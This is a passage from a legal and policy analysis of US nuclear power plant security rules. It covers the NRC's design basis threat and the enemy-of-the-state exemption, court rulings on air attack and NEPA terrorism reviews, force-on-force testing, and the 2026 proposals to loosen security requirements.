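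Each operator first had to set up barriers that would stop the vehicle. Ditches, earth banks and concrete-filled posts were enough for most of the perimeter, with movable barriers at the entrances. The operator then had to assume that the bomb went off where the vehicle hit the barrier and work out whether the blast would damage the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. It could count on backup equipment that would survive the blast, but only if it had protected that equipment as vital. If the blast would do too much damage, the operator had to move the barrier further out or find some other protection.

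The NRC expected 80 to 90 percent of sites to achieve a safe distance by putting barriers near their existing perimeter. It estimated that this would cost from $290,000 for the smallest site facing a passenger car to $2.955 million for the largest facing a heavy truck. The remaining sites might pay up to $3.655 million. Operators had until the end of February 1996 to finish the work.

### The industry's appeal to 50.13

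The industry's main representative, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, agreed that plants should be able to shut down safely after an explosion outside the protected area, and mostly argued about details and deadlines. But the council, a second industry group and several power companies also objected on legal grounds. They said that adding a vehicle bomb to the DBT raised it to the level of an attack by an enemy of the United States, and that 50.13 relieved them of defending against such an attack.

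This argument had some merit. The operators' duty had grown with each revision, and if the NRC could keep adding weapons that operators had to defend against, it might eventually add those of an army. The example that prompted the rule was also awkward for the NRC, since a conspiracy linked to foreign extremists closely resembles an attack by an enemy who is an "other person".

In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the Turkey Point dispute as one about a missile attack from Cuba and found a "significant difference in the practicality" between defending against missiles and building a vehicle barrier at a safe distance. The comparison was convenient, since the 1967 rule covers sabotage as well as missiles. Still, a row of concrete posts costing less than $4 million was clearly practicable.

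The NRC also argued that the AEC had meant to excuse companies only from measures that were the "assigned responsibility of the nation's defense establishment". The AEC's 1967 notice largely supports this, though it names the internal security agencies as well as the armed forces.

The NRC's best point was that nobody needed a foreign state's help to build a vehicle bomb, because the vehicle, the explosives and the knowledge were all available in the United States. A bomb at a plant's gate would therefore not "almost certainly" be the work of an enemy. When the industry called the new threat "para-military", the NRC replied that the DBT already described an armed, trained group and that some such groups were entirely domestic. It concluded that 50.13 was irrelevant to the new rule. It added that accepting the industry's argument would shift the job of guarding nuclear plants to the federal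 government just because the list of threats now included a vehicle bomb, and that the companies had given no persuasive reason for such a radical change.

### Why the NRC called it prudence

The NRC called the barriers a matter of prudence and did not claim that plants without them were unsafe in the legal sense. It had found no actual vehicle threat to the nuclear industry, so it concluded that neither event required it to redefine adequate protection.

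The label affected whether the NRC could consider cost. In 1987, as Hall explains, the D.C. Circuit had held that the agency may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it demands more than that. The NRC's rule on changes to existing plants required it to show that the extra protection was substantial and worth the money.

This helped operators whose vital equipment was close to the site boundary. They still had to keep vehicles out, but if full protection against the bomb was too expensive for what it added, they could propose something cheaper that gave "substantial" protection. If the NRC had treated the bomb as a question of adequate protection, it could not have excused them from full protection because of its cost. One commenter objected to the concession for this reason.

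It also left the rule open to criticism from the other side. Industry groups and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the NRC had not quantified the rule's benefit, although four of the committee's members thought the rule prudent. The NRC answered that nobody could put a credible probability on a terrorist attack. It had instead assumed that attackers set off the bomb at the worst places inside one plant's protected area, and found that the contribution to the risk of core damage could be high.

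That calculation covers what happens after an attack begins, but not how often attacks occur, so it cannot show by itself that the barriers were worth buying. Deinken's figure for the property damage from a severe accident was up to $6 billion in 1970s dollars. At $6 billion, to justify a $3 million barrier on property damage alone, the NRC had to believe that it would remove roughly a one-in-2,000 chance of such a loss over its lifetime. Nobody knew whether the real chance was higher or lower, but the spending was not extravagant.

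The NRC later departed from this approach. It described its next major revision of the DBT as redefining the security needed for adequate protection (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007).

### Who assigns the task?

After 1994 an operator could no longer expect 50.13 to excuse it from defending against a threat because the attackers were well armed or had foreign connections. In the NRC's view, the rule covered tasks assigned to the armed forces, which did not include stopping a truck at the gate. As late as 2003, Hirsch and colleagues wrote that the NRC did not require plants to defend in any way against enemies of the United States, including "sub-national groups". That was true of the text of 50.13, but guards had to resist any attackers within the DBT, whoever had sent them.

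The NRC cited no law, presidential order or military plan that divides the defence of a nuclear plant between its owner and the armed forces. It inferred the division from what a company could practically do. That reasoning was adequate for truck bombs, because the companies could clearly build the barriers, but it did not commit the armed forces to anything.

In practice the NRC decides, and courts have given it broad discretion. Under the doctrine that Hall applied in 2009, courts must accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading is plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text.

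The NRC's reply to the industry also contained two tests that can conflict. The first is whether a company can practically defend against the attack, and the second is whether the attackers would need a foreign state behind them. Under both tests, the operator is responsible for defending against a truck bomb. The tests conflict in the Oak Ridge hijacking, because the three hijackers had no state behind them, but no power company could have shot down the airliner they threatened to crash into an atomic site.

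## The 2007 threat rule and the court case over air attack

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners and flew two of them into the World Trade Center. The attacks raised the problem of the Oak Ridge hijacking again, on a far larger scale. The NRC had to decide whether to include such an attack in the design basis threat (DBT), and did not decide until March 2007.

Citing the 9/11 Commission's report, Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that Al Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York, presumably Indian Point. They decided against it partly because they expected the airspace to be defended, and Lyman says they were wrong. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, and co-wrote the 2003 article that called the old DBT far too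 weak. Soon after the attacks, two of Lyman's allies asked the NRC's chairman to seek anti-aircraft weapons and National Guard troops for the plants. The chairman replied that the agency was evaluating its requirements and its legal authority.

### From emergency orders to a new rule

The NRC first sent its licensees emergency orders, in February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003. It kept the details secret but later described some of the main points. The first order required operators to plan for a range of threats, including the impact of an aircraft, and to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. The April 2003 order strengthened the DBT. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that turned this order into a regulation, says operators had to meet it by adding guards, patrols and barriers, checking vehicles further from the plant, training their officers better and screening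 employees more thoroughly.

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian group, petitioned for a stricter DBT that matched the abilities of the September 11 attackers, plus a margin of safety. It also wanted operators to build shields against aircraft. The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition.

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT and consider twelve factors in doing so. The NRC dealt with them in the final rule as follows.

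| Factor Congress listed | What the NRC did in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Assumed attackers who could come in several groups and from several directions |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack; kept an older provision on incapacitating agents |
| Large numbers of attackers in coordinated teams | Added multiple groups; kept the number of attackers secret |
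| Help from several employees | Removed wording that limited inside help to one individual |
| Suicide attacks | Stated that attackers would be willing to "kill or be killed" |
| Attacks by water and air | Added boats that carry attackers and boats that carry bombs; left out aircraft |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording that capped the attackers' weapons; expanded the vehicle bomb |
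| Attackers who know how a plant works | Assumed they could identify the equipment they needed to destroy |
| Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of an attack and relied on the 2002 order |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Left them to a separate order and a planned rule |
| Emergency planning around plants | Left it to separate orders and drills |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

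Unlike the 1994 rule, the new one covered truck bombs used as part of a coordinated assault, in which the blast might open a gap for gunmen. It also dropped the requirement that the vehicle be a four-wheel drive.

The number of attackers caused more argument. Several commenters thought plants should be ready for 19, the number who took part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC pointed to an official report that described four separate hijackings, which would mean teams of four or five, but conceded that the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. It said it had based its own number on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. The public could not check that number because it is in restricted guidance. The NRC can also revise the guidance without a new public rulemaking, as long as it stays within the broad wording of the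 rule. Both critics and the industry, which had to pay for whatever the guidance required, objected to this arrangement.

### What a private force can reasonably do

Before 2007 the NRC had avoided defining how far the DBT could go because it wanted to keep its flexibility. In 2007 it told commenters that the DBT described attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". This reasonable-expectation standard has since determined how responsibility for defense is divided between operators and the state.

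The NRC justified the standard mainly by the weapons that guards may carry. Most guards could use only weapons that civilians may legally own. Congress had just allowed the NRC to authorize more powerful ones, but the heaviest weapons would stay with the military and the police. The NRC argued that it would be unreasonable to require guards to defend against a threat they could defeat only with weapons they could not have. So if guards acquire better means of defence, the NRC can expect more of them, and it said that this need not conflict with the enemy-of-the-state rule.

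Weapons law does much less to explain limits on the size of a guard force. A company can put 30 officers on a shift instead of 10 if it pays them, so what a private force can do depends partly on how much it is reasonable to make the company spend. Some commenters suspected that the NRC was covertly considering cost, which it may not do when deciding what adequate protection requires. The agency denied it. An appeals court later accepted the denial and suggested that a company might struggle to house and maintain a private "standing army" whatever the cost. That is plausible for a force of hundreds, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10 officers and 20.

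Other commenters wanted a clear line between the operator's responsibility and the government's. The NRC replied that such a line was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred that operators, police and federal agencies plan together. It expected guards to resist any attack, although they would be less effective against stronger attackers.

Some people asked whether federal forces should take over the whole job of defending a reactor if guards could not stop an aircraft. The NRC thought they should not, because a military unit on the site would answer to different commanders from the staff running the reactor, which could confuse everyone during an attack. The NRC could relieve an operator of a duty, but it admitted that it had no power to put guards under federal control or to demand that troops take over that duty.

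### One armed team, two senders

Both critics and companies raised the enemy-of-the-state rule (50.13) again. The critics asked why al Qaeda was not an "enemy of the United States", since the NRC's own reasoning in 1994 seemed to apply to the group. The companies argued that the design basis threat (DBT) had reached its limit and that any further increase would violate the rule.

The NRC answered that the DBT "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries." The DBT lists adversaries' capabilities, and a force that exceeds them is beyond the DBT whether or not it counts as an enemy of the state.

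Suppose six people cut through a plant's fence at night. They have automatic rifles and hand-carried explosives, and they know which pumps to destroy. Assume the design basis threat (DBT) includes a team of this strength. In one version, a foreign intelligence service sent them, and in the other, a terrorist group did.

If the NRC sorted attackers by identity, the government's team would clearly fall under 50.13, and an applicant would not need to take measures specifically against it. The terrorists would be harder to classify. A narrow reading of "enemy" makes them criminals, whom the operator has to stop, while a broad reading makes them an "other person" hostile to the United States, which excuses the operator again. Guards at the fence could not apply either reading, and investigators might need months to find out who had sent the team.

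If threats are sorted by capability, both teams fall within the DBT, and the operator must defeat them. If each team also had an armed helicopter, both would be beyond the DBT, and the state would have to deal with them. Under the narrow reading of identity, the operator would still be responsible for defending against the terrorists with the helicopter, although its guards could do little about them.

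Capability is a better test than identity for deciding which attackers guards must handle, but identity still affects where the NRC sets the limit. A government can recruit an insider, steal the plant's security plans or pair the assault with a cyber attack more easily than most terrorist groups can. The operator must defend against these advantages only if the NRC has included them in the DBT. When the NRC chose the number of attackers, it studied terrorist attacks, the usual size of terrorist groups and terrorists' training manuals. A government might send a larger team than terrorists normally do, and that team would exceed the DBT because the NRC had based the number on terrorists.

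The attacker's identity still mattered to the agency to some extent. While explaining the limits on private guards, it added that it had already decided not to make operators defend against "Enemies of the State" as defined in 50.13. It never told the commenters whether al Qaeda qualified as one.

### The challenge to the rule

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the 2007 rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The State of New York and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California citizens' group, joined the case, and California supported them.

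The petitioners' main complaint, as Hall reports it, was that a limit based on what guards can do does not ensure adequate protection of the public. If terrorists obtain a weapon that no guard can stop, people living near a plant are in more danger, yet under the reasonable-expectation standard the operator has no duty to defeat it. Since a licence depends on adequate protection, the petitioners had good reason to ask for a standard based on the danger to the public.

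They wanted the NRC to consider the shields from the 2004 petition, which supporters called "beamhenge", not to have power companies shoot down airliners. Builders would set steel I-beams in the ground some distance from the important buildings and string cables and netting between them, so that an aircraft would hit the structure first. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule favoured this or a similar barrier. According to the petition, such shields would enable plants to withstand a jumbo jet. The NRC rejected them because it thought its existing measures were enough, and in its notice it did not report any test of whether the shields would work or any estimate of what they would cost.

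The petitioners also had a precedent. In 1994 the NRC had made operators build barriers against truck bombs, so why not against aircraft?

### The majority's answer

Hall, writing for herself and one colleague, upheld the rule in 2009. The majority thought the reasonable-expectation standard was not new, because the NRC had always included only credible attackers whom private guards could engage, such as armed people and vehicles, and in 2007 had merely stated this practice.

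The majority then compared an airliner to a missile. Guards can fight attackers who use a truck to get into a plant, but a hijacked airliner is itself the weapon, and no crew is left to fight after the impact. Only anti-aircraft weapons could stop it earlier, and private guards do not have them. The majority concluded that the reasoning behind the enemy-of-the-state rule also applied to terrorists in the air, even though they had no state behind them.

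The NRC had given practical reasons for keeping such weapons out of private hands. Guards would have very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and a missile or falling wreckage could hurt people nearby. These reasons are convincing, but they concern active defence and don't apply to passive barriers such as steel beams.

The majority dealt with the shields by having the NRC first ask whether guards can engage an attacker. If they can, the attacker goes into the DBT, and the agency then considers barriers that would help. Otherwise, it does not have to consider barriers as part of the DBT. This order settles the case, but the truck bomb fits it awkwardly, because a suicide bomber who sets off the bomb at the barrier leaves no crew to fight either, and distance protects the reactor. Still, guards have some chance of shooting the driver on the way in, while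 rifle fire would not stop an airliner.

The majority replied to the argument from precedent that the NRC had called the 1994 barriers prudent, not necessary for adequate protection. The barriers were therefore no evidence that adequate protection required barriers against aircraft. This was a fair account of 1994 but a weaker answer for 2007, when the NRC described its new DBT, which included truck bombs, as part of what adequate protection required.

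The majority gave a better reply in a footnote. The United States has far fewer aircraft than trucks or boats, and the government regulates aircraft much more closely. Federal agencies can watch the airspace in a way they cannot watch every road, so it was reasonable to rely on them more against attack by air than against attack by road.

### Relying on other agencies

The NRC still had a duty to provide adequate protection even though it left aircraft out of the design basis threat (DBT). It argued that other agencies would probably stop an attack, and that operators could limit the damage if those agencies failed. The court's majority found neither claim implausible.

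To support the first claim, the NRC listed changes in aviation since 2001, such as reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and better passenger screening. In March 2006 it had also gathered officials from the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the FBI to talk through an aircraft attack on a plant and confirm who would do what. This was more than the AEC had offered in 1967, when it only named the country's defence and internal security forces. A discussion can test whether officials know their roles, but it can't show whether a fighter jet would arrive in time. Most of the aviation measures applied to airlines and would do little to stop a small private plane.

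The majority relied on *Riverkeeper v. Collins*, a 2004 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. That court had held that the NRC did not abdicate its duty by leaving defence against air attack to other agencies, because relying on another part of the government is different from ignoring a risk. It noted that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Defense Department had acted more than once to protect the airspace over particular plants after threats that seemed credible. This is some evidence that the arrangement works when there is a warning. The court also wrote that the NRC's conclusion, "right or wrong", would not be an abdication. The judges were checking that the agency had considered the matter and did not assess how good the air defences were.

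The second claim depended on engineering studies of a limited number of plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said these studies found a low likelihood that a large aircraft would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health, and that even then staff would have time to act. This finding did not rule out a crash that damages the core without a large release, and it applied only to the plants studied. Earlier inspections had found significant differences in how well plants had prepared to limit the damage, so the results would not necessarily hold for other plants. The agency had ordered further measures in June 2006.

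The majority also rejected the petitioners' argument based on Congress's instruction to the NRC to "consider" air attack. It held that the NRC had considered air attack at length before deciding not to include it in the rule.

### Judge Thomas's dissent

The third judge, Thomas, agreed with more of this than one might expect. He accepted the reasonable-expectation standard as a way to divide responsibility between public and private forces. He would still have granted the petition on air attack, because the NRC had dismissed the danger without dealing with the evidence against it. He cited several studies:

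- The German Reactor Safety Organisation (2002) found that an aircraft strike could destroy much of a reactor building and release radioactivity.
- Indian Point's owners (1982) warned that even a light aircraft hitting the control building could lead to a core meltdown.
- Ian Wall (1974) similarly concluded that a small plane could damage a reactor core.
- Argonne National Laboratory (1982) described how a strike could cause a sudden loss of pressure in the secondary cooling system, and then serious damage or even a total meltdown.
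- The NRC itself (2001) found a substantial chance of catastrophic damage to spent fuel pools.

These studies mostly describe the damage an aircraft could do rather than the damage it probably would do. The majority noted that the worst sequence required several failures at once and depended heavily on the plant's design. Three of the studies were at least 25 years old when the NRC issued its rule, and the German one concerned German reactors. The studies could not reflect everything operators had done since 2002 to limit the damage from a crash.

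The NRC could have made all these points itself. Thomas objected that its rule did not mention the contrary studies, and a court may set aside a decision when an agency ignores evidence against it. The NRC also had not shown the judges its own reassuring studies, even in private with passages blacked out. Thomas was probably right on this narrower point, because an agency that asks for trust on the grounds that its evidence is secret should at least let the judges see that evidence.

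He also found no explanation of why the NRC feared a truck bomb but not an airliner, or why it thought barriers were essential against truck bombs but not worth considering against airliners. Together, his two positions imply that what guards can do may determine who has to fight an attacker, but not what the operator has to build. Neither the agency nor the majority adopted this view.

### What footnote 8 did to *Siegel*

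The majority borrowed the reasoning of the enemy-of-the-state rule, but in footnote 8 they limited the 1968 decision that had upheld it. Hall wrote that the AEC's broad discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage "would not apply today" because the NRC had set up design basis threats under the adequate protection standard and Congress had since told the NRC which threats to consider.

The footnote matters most for sabotage. The AEC could once have left defense against all saboteurs to the government, as its appeal board nearly did in the Indian Point case. If Hall was right, the NRC could no longer do so. It would have to consider the threats on Congress's list and explain what it did about them.

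But the footnote did not strike down 50.13 or require operators to defend against any particular enemy. The majority did not need it to reach their result, so another court could give it little weight. They also held that the NRC can consider a threat without having to include it in the rule, which left the agency most of its freedom in practice. Siegel would have received a reasoned answer about Cuban bombers, but the plant probably would not have needed stronger protection against them.

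### How well guards meet the DBT

All of this assumes that guards can defeat attackers within the DBT. The NRC began testing them with mock assaults in 1991. By 1998, according to Lyman, it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then running, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating the destruction of enough equipment to melt the core. They failed even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests.

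The NRC ended the programme that summer. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and the agency restored the programme after the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a "meaningless" rubber stamp. The NRC was about to adopt the idea when the September 11 attacks made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress made the NRC's exercises, held every three years, a legal requirement.

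Results then improved a good deal. Lyman puts the failure rate since the reform at about 5 to 10 percent a year, or one or two of the around 20 plants tested. The Congressional Research Service's figures for 2012 are roughly consistent with his estimate. The improvement is more impressive because the NRC had meanwhile made the attacking force larger.

Lyman has campaigned for stricter security for decades, but these numbers do not help his case, and they suggest that regular testing worked. They also do not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. Guards know that an exercise is coming, while real attackers might know less about the plant than the mock team does. No exercise at the level of the DBT can show how guards would do against a stronger force.

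Such figures may soon be harder to find. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC's commissioners voted in April 2026 to stop leading the exercises by 2028. Operators will run them, but the NRC will still choose the target and will observe one exercise at each plant in every cycle. It will also drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, the official in charge of reactor regulation, argued that operators know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides would concentrate on learning if there were no verdict.

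The regulator also needs exercises to show whether the guards can do their job. A company that helps plan the attack on its own plant has an interest in a good result, though Groom may be right that people learn more when they are not defending a score. Lyman considers the change legally doubtful under the 2005 Act. It comes with a cut in routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

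### The June 2026 proposal

Two months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to loosen the security requirements themselves. President Trump had ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The proposal was still not final in late October. On 28 October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule, on test data from government reactor projects, was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the president's order.

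Operators would still have to protect their plants against the DBT, but the NRC would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders and let each operator work out how many it needs. Drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock assault every three years instead of every year.

An operator could also rely on the police for some or all of its armed response, though it would need the commissioners' prior approval to rely on them entirely. Relying on police would blur a distinction central to the 2007 rule, which based the operator's duty on what a private force could do. In 2007 the NRC had also defended private guards on the ground that they trained for the particular problems of a nuclear plant and answered to the same management as the people running the reactor, neither of which is true of local police.

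The NRC's case is strongest for new reactors. Designers of the existing plants gave no thought to security, so operators had to add guards and fences later. A new reactor might be so small or so well protected that attackers within the DBT could not cause a large release whatever they destroyed. If the company could show this without counting on guards or emergency action by its staff, the NRC would excuse it from most of the physical security rule, since armed guards would add little protection at such a reactor. Deinken made a similar case in the 1970s for building security into the design.

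The same reasoning leads to a more contentious change. Guards must now prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the proposal, the goal would instead be to prevent a release that exceeded certain radiation doses off the site. The NRC explained that some new designs lack a conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by continuing their current practice.

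In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objected that attackers could cause an accident worse than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without the guards failing in their duty. The Three Mile Island accident melted much of a reactor's core, but the containment kept most of the radioactivity in. Existing operators could choose whether to adopt the new goal. One that did would depend more on its containment and on the calculations behind the dose limits, and it would have less margin of safety if the containment failed or the calculations were wrong.

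Lyman also doubted that police could replace guards, because they have other emergencies, might arrive late and lack the training and equipment. UCS did not mention that the commissioners would have to approve sole reliance on police, which is an important safeguard if they apply it strictly. UCS welcomed one part of the plan, stricter protection against theft for some of the more highly enriched fuel that new reactors will use.

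In a passage on storing security documents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) referred to "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors". In 2007 it had said that the design basis threat (DBT) did not focus on the attackers' identity or sponsorship. The two statements are hard to reconcile if both describe whom guards have to resist. They are easier to reconcile if the later one describes where the NRC gets its list of attackers' capabilities, since it based the number of attackers on the record of terrorist groups. The later statement also appears only in the explanation of a proposal, so it does not change the DBT, and guards would still have to stop six foreign agents with rifles.

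The remark helped justify a proposed rule change. Operators must keep sensitive details of their security on computers with no network connection. The NRC called this too restrictive, partly because of the DBT's focus on non-state actors, and proposed to let people view the documents over a network with approved security controls. It also argued that cybersecurity had matured and that the present rule burdened companies designing new reactors. But a foreign intelligence service is more likely than most terrorist groups to be able to break into such a network, and it could pass a plant's security plans to an armed team that was otherwise well within the DBT.

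## Assessing attacks that the operator need not repel

Under the 2007 threat rule, which Hall upheld in 2009, an operator does not have to defend its plant against an airliner, but someone might still have to work out what an airliner would do to it. Deinken had argued in the 1970s that the AEC could not disregard the effects of an attack just because the military would deal with it. After September 11, 2001, campaigners in California made a similar argument in court, and the NRC fought it. Yet in 2009 the NRC required the designers of new reactors to study the effects of an airliner crash. It may now let that requirement lapse.

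### The spent fuel store at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001 the power company Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store spent fuel in dry casks at Diablo Canyon, its two-reactor plant on the California coast. It expected to run out of storage space in 2006, and the reactors would have had to shut down if it did not add more. The company planned to place 140 casks on seven concrete pads. Each cask would be a welded steel canister inside a concrete shell that let air circulate and cool the canister.

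San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a local citizen relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to ask the NRC to study what an attack on the store would do to the environment. The Act requires an agency to study a project's significant environmental effects and show the public that it has considered them before approving the project, but does not stop it from approving a harmful one. The agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but must write a full environmental impact statement if it cannot rule out significant effects.

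The NRC refused because it had decided in December 2002, in cases about other nuclear sites, that NEPA never required it to consider terrorism. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) sets out and rejects the agency's four reasons. Judge Thomas, who dissented in the air attack case three years later, wrote the opinion.

The NRC's main reason was that a terrorist attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence. It relied on a 1983 Supreme Court decision about people who feared the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The Court held that the NRC did not have to study their psychological distress, because NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The Court compared this test to proximate cause, which limits people's liability to harms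 closely enough connected to what they did.

Thomas thought this test applied to a different link in the causal chain. The 1983 case was about whether a physical change would affect people's minds, while the Diablo Canyon case was about whether a licence could lead to a physical change, namely an attack on the store. For that link, the Ninth Circuit asked only whether the event was "remote and highly speculative". It had used this standard in 1988 to excuse the Air Force from studying nuclear war before building an emergency communications network, so an attack by a foreign state might still be too remote to study. But the NRC could not easily call a terrorist attack too remote while it was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against terrorists.

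The NRC also argued that nobody could determine the risk of an attack and that any analysis would therefore be meaningless. The court answered that the agency could study likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation without knowing the probability of an attack. This is convincing, because the NRC had done much the same in 1994, when it calculated what a vehicle bomb would do to a plant but declined to estimate how likely such an attack was. The court was less convincing when it cited the national terrorism alert system as evidence that the risk could be quantified, because a nationwide alert level gives almost no information about the risk to one fuel store.

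The third reason was that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. That was true, but the petitioners had asked for the range of likely effects, and federal rules still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

Finally, the NRC said that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The court held that secrecy might change how the agency carried out its review but did not excuse it from doing one. The public could also give the NRC information even without seeing the results. The AEC's 1967 argument from secrecy had the same weakness.

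The court sent the matter back to the NRC without finding that an attack was likely or that the store was badly designed. Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, as a Department of Justice brief records, but the ruling stood.

### Oyster Creek and the question of cause

The owner of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey applied to extend its licence by 20 years. The state's environmental department wanted the NRC to study what would happen if a hijacked aircraft crashed into the plant, and how to limit the damage. The NRC refused again. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the refusal.

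The judges disagreed openly with the Ninth Circuit and applied the "reasonably close causal relationship" test. They thought the link between the licence and an aircraft attack was too weak, because an attack would require a crime by someone else and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it. They also compared the case with their own 1999 decision on the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which held that the makers of the fertilizer in the bomb were not responsible for what the bombers did with it.

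The Third Circuit also relied on a 2004 Supreme Court decision about Mexican trucks. A federal agency had written safety rules for the trucks but had no power to keep them out of the country, so the Supreme Court did not make it study the pollution from the extra traffic. The Third Circuit concluded that an agency's duty to study extends roughly as far as its control. Since the NRC does not control the airspace over a plant, it did not have to study an attack from the air.

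This reasoning confuses causing a harm with failing to analyse it. Suppose a county licenses a fuel depot next to a school, and an arsonist later sets the depot on fire. The arsonist caused the fire, and a court might refuse to make the county pay for the damage. But parents could still complain that the county approved the site without asking what a fire there would do. Their complaint is about how the county made its decision, and it would be just as valid if there had been no arson.

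NEPA mostly concerns the second kind of failure. It still needs some causal limit, because agencies cannot study everything that might follow from a decision. But the rule about intervening criminals comes from the law of damages, where courts use it to decide who pays, and the Third Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that the rule normally presupposes negligence.

The argument about control is stronger, but it applies better to the truck case than to the reactor case. The truck agency could not have acted on the results of a study. The NRC cannot order a fighter jet into the air, but it can refuse a licence or require changes to a plant, and the judges wrote that the NRC controls whether equipment could withstand an accident.

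The court had a second reason, which was enough to decide the case. In a 1996 study covering all plants, the NRC had said that it expected sabotage to cause no worse core damage or releases than an accident that started inside the plant. It had also examined ways to limit severe accidents at Oyster Creek. New Jersey offered no evidence that an aircraft attack would be different, and the judges put the burden on the state to show that the NRC could do a more meaningful analysis. That criticism of New Jersey's case is fair, but the 1996 finding was an expectation about sabotage in general, published five years before the September 11 attacks.

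The Third Circuit's position also has a practical argument in its favor. If a possible terrorist attack is enough to require a study, agencies might have to write one for every bridge, stadium and office block they approve. The Ninth Circuit's rule did spread beyond nuclear plants when the court applied it to the redevelopment of a Navy site in downtown San Diego in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016). But the court found the Navy's review sufficient, so the burden was at least manageable in that case.

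### The study the NRC carried out

The NRC's staff published a new assessment for Diablo Canyon in August 2007. According to the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), they used information from police and intelligence agencies to choose "plausible" scenarios, including a ground assault and the crash of a large aircraft. They then took estimates of the radiation release from general studies of cask stores and checked that the assumptions suited Diablo Canyon. Even in the most severe scenarios, they projected that the nearest resident would receive less than 5 rem, the normal annual limit for nuclear workers under US rules. They concluded that the store would have no significant effect on the environment and did not need a full impact statement.

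Mothers for Peace thought the doses were suspiciously small. It argued that attackers could set fire to the metal cladding of the fuel inside a canister and contaminate a wide area, and it inferred that the staff had left such fires out of its analysis. The staff told the commissioners that it knew about such fires and that the scenarios did not change its conclusion. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine the secret analysis, and the NRC refused.

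The court upheld the refusal in 2011, again in an opinion by Thomas. No law required a closed hearing, and the judges accepted that the risk of disclosure could outweigh the benefit, even if the group's lawyer and expert had security clearances. The campaigners had therefore won a study whose most important assumptions they could not check. The study's low estimates of radiation doses may well be right, since the fuel is solid and the casks are very strong, but outsiders have to rely on the NRC's judgment.

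The NRC complied in the western states but maintained elsewhere that NEPA did not require it to consider terrorism. The Oyster Creek ruling had split the appeals courts, as the law blog Legal Planet noted in *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), so whether the NRC had to study an attack depended on where the plant was.

### What the designer of a new reactor must show

Three months after the Oyster Creek ruling, the NRC adopted the aircraft impact rule, 10 CFR 50.150. The rule requires the company designing the reactor to study the effects of an aircraft impact, whereas under NEPA the agency does the study.

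The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) explains how a reactor's designer assesses an aircraft impact. The designer starts with a crash that the Commission specifies. The aircraft is an airliner of the kind used for long flights in the United States, with a typical load of fuel, and its speed and angle reflect what both skilled and unskilled pilots could manage near the ground. The exact figures are secret. The designer then works out how the impact would damage the structure, how the shock and vibration would affect equipment, and how the fuel would burn and spread.

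To pass, the design must keep either the core cooled or the containment intact, and must also keep either the spent fuel cooled or its pool intact. Designers can use realistic assumptions instead of the most pessimistic ones, but their designs must rely less than existing plants do on staff taking the right action after the crash. Designers might strengthen a wall, put duplicate cooling equipment in different parts of the plant, or use more than one source of power. The NRC also suggested smaller measures, such as an extra water pipe and hose near an area that might catch fire.

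The original proposal was weaker, since it asked designers to avoid or limit the effects of a crash only "to the extent practicable". The NRC considered adding a limit on the radiation dose to the public. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main representative, opposed the limit because the NRC used the same limits for events that a plant had to withstand as part of its basic design. The institute suggested the conditions on cooling and containment instead, and the NRC adopted them.

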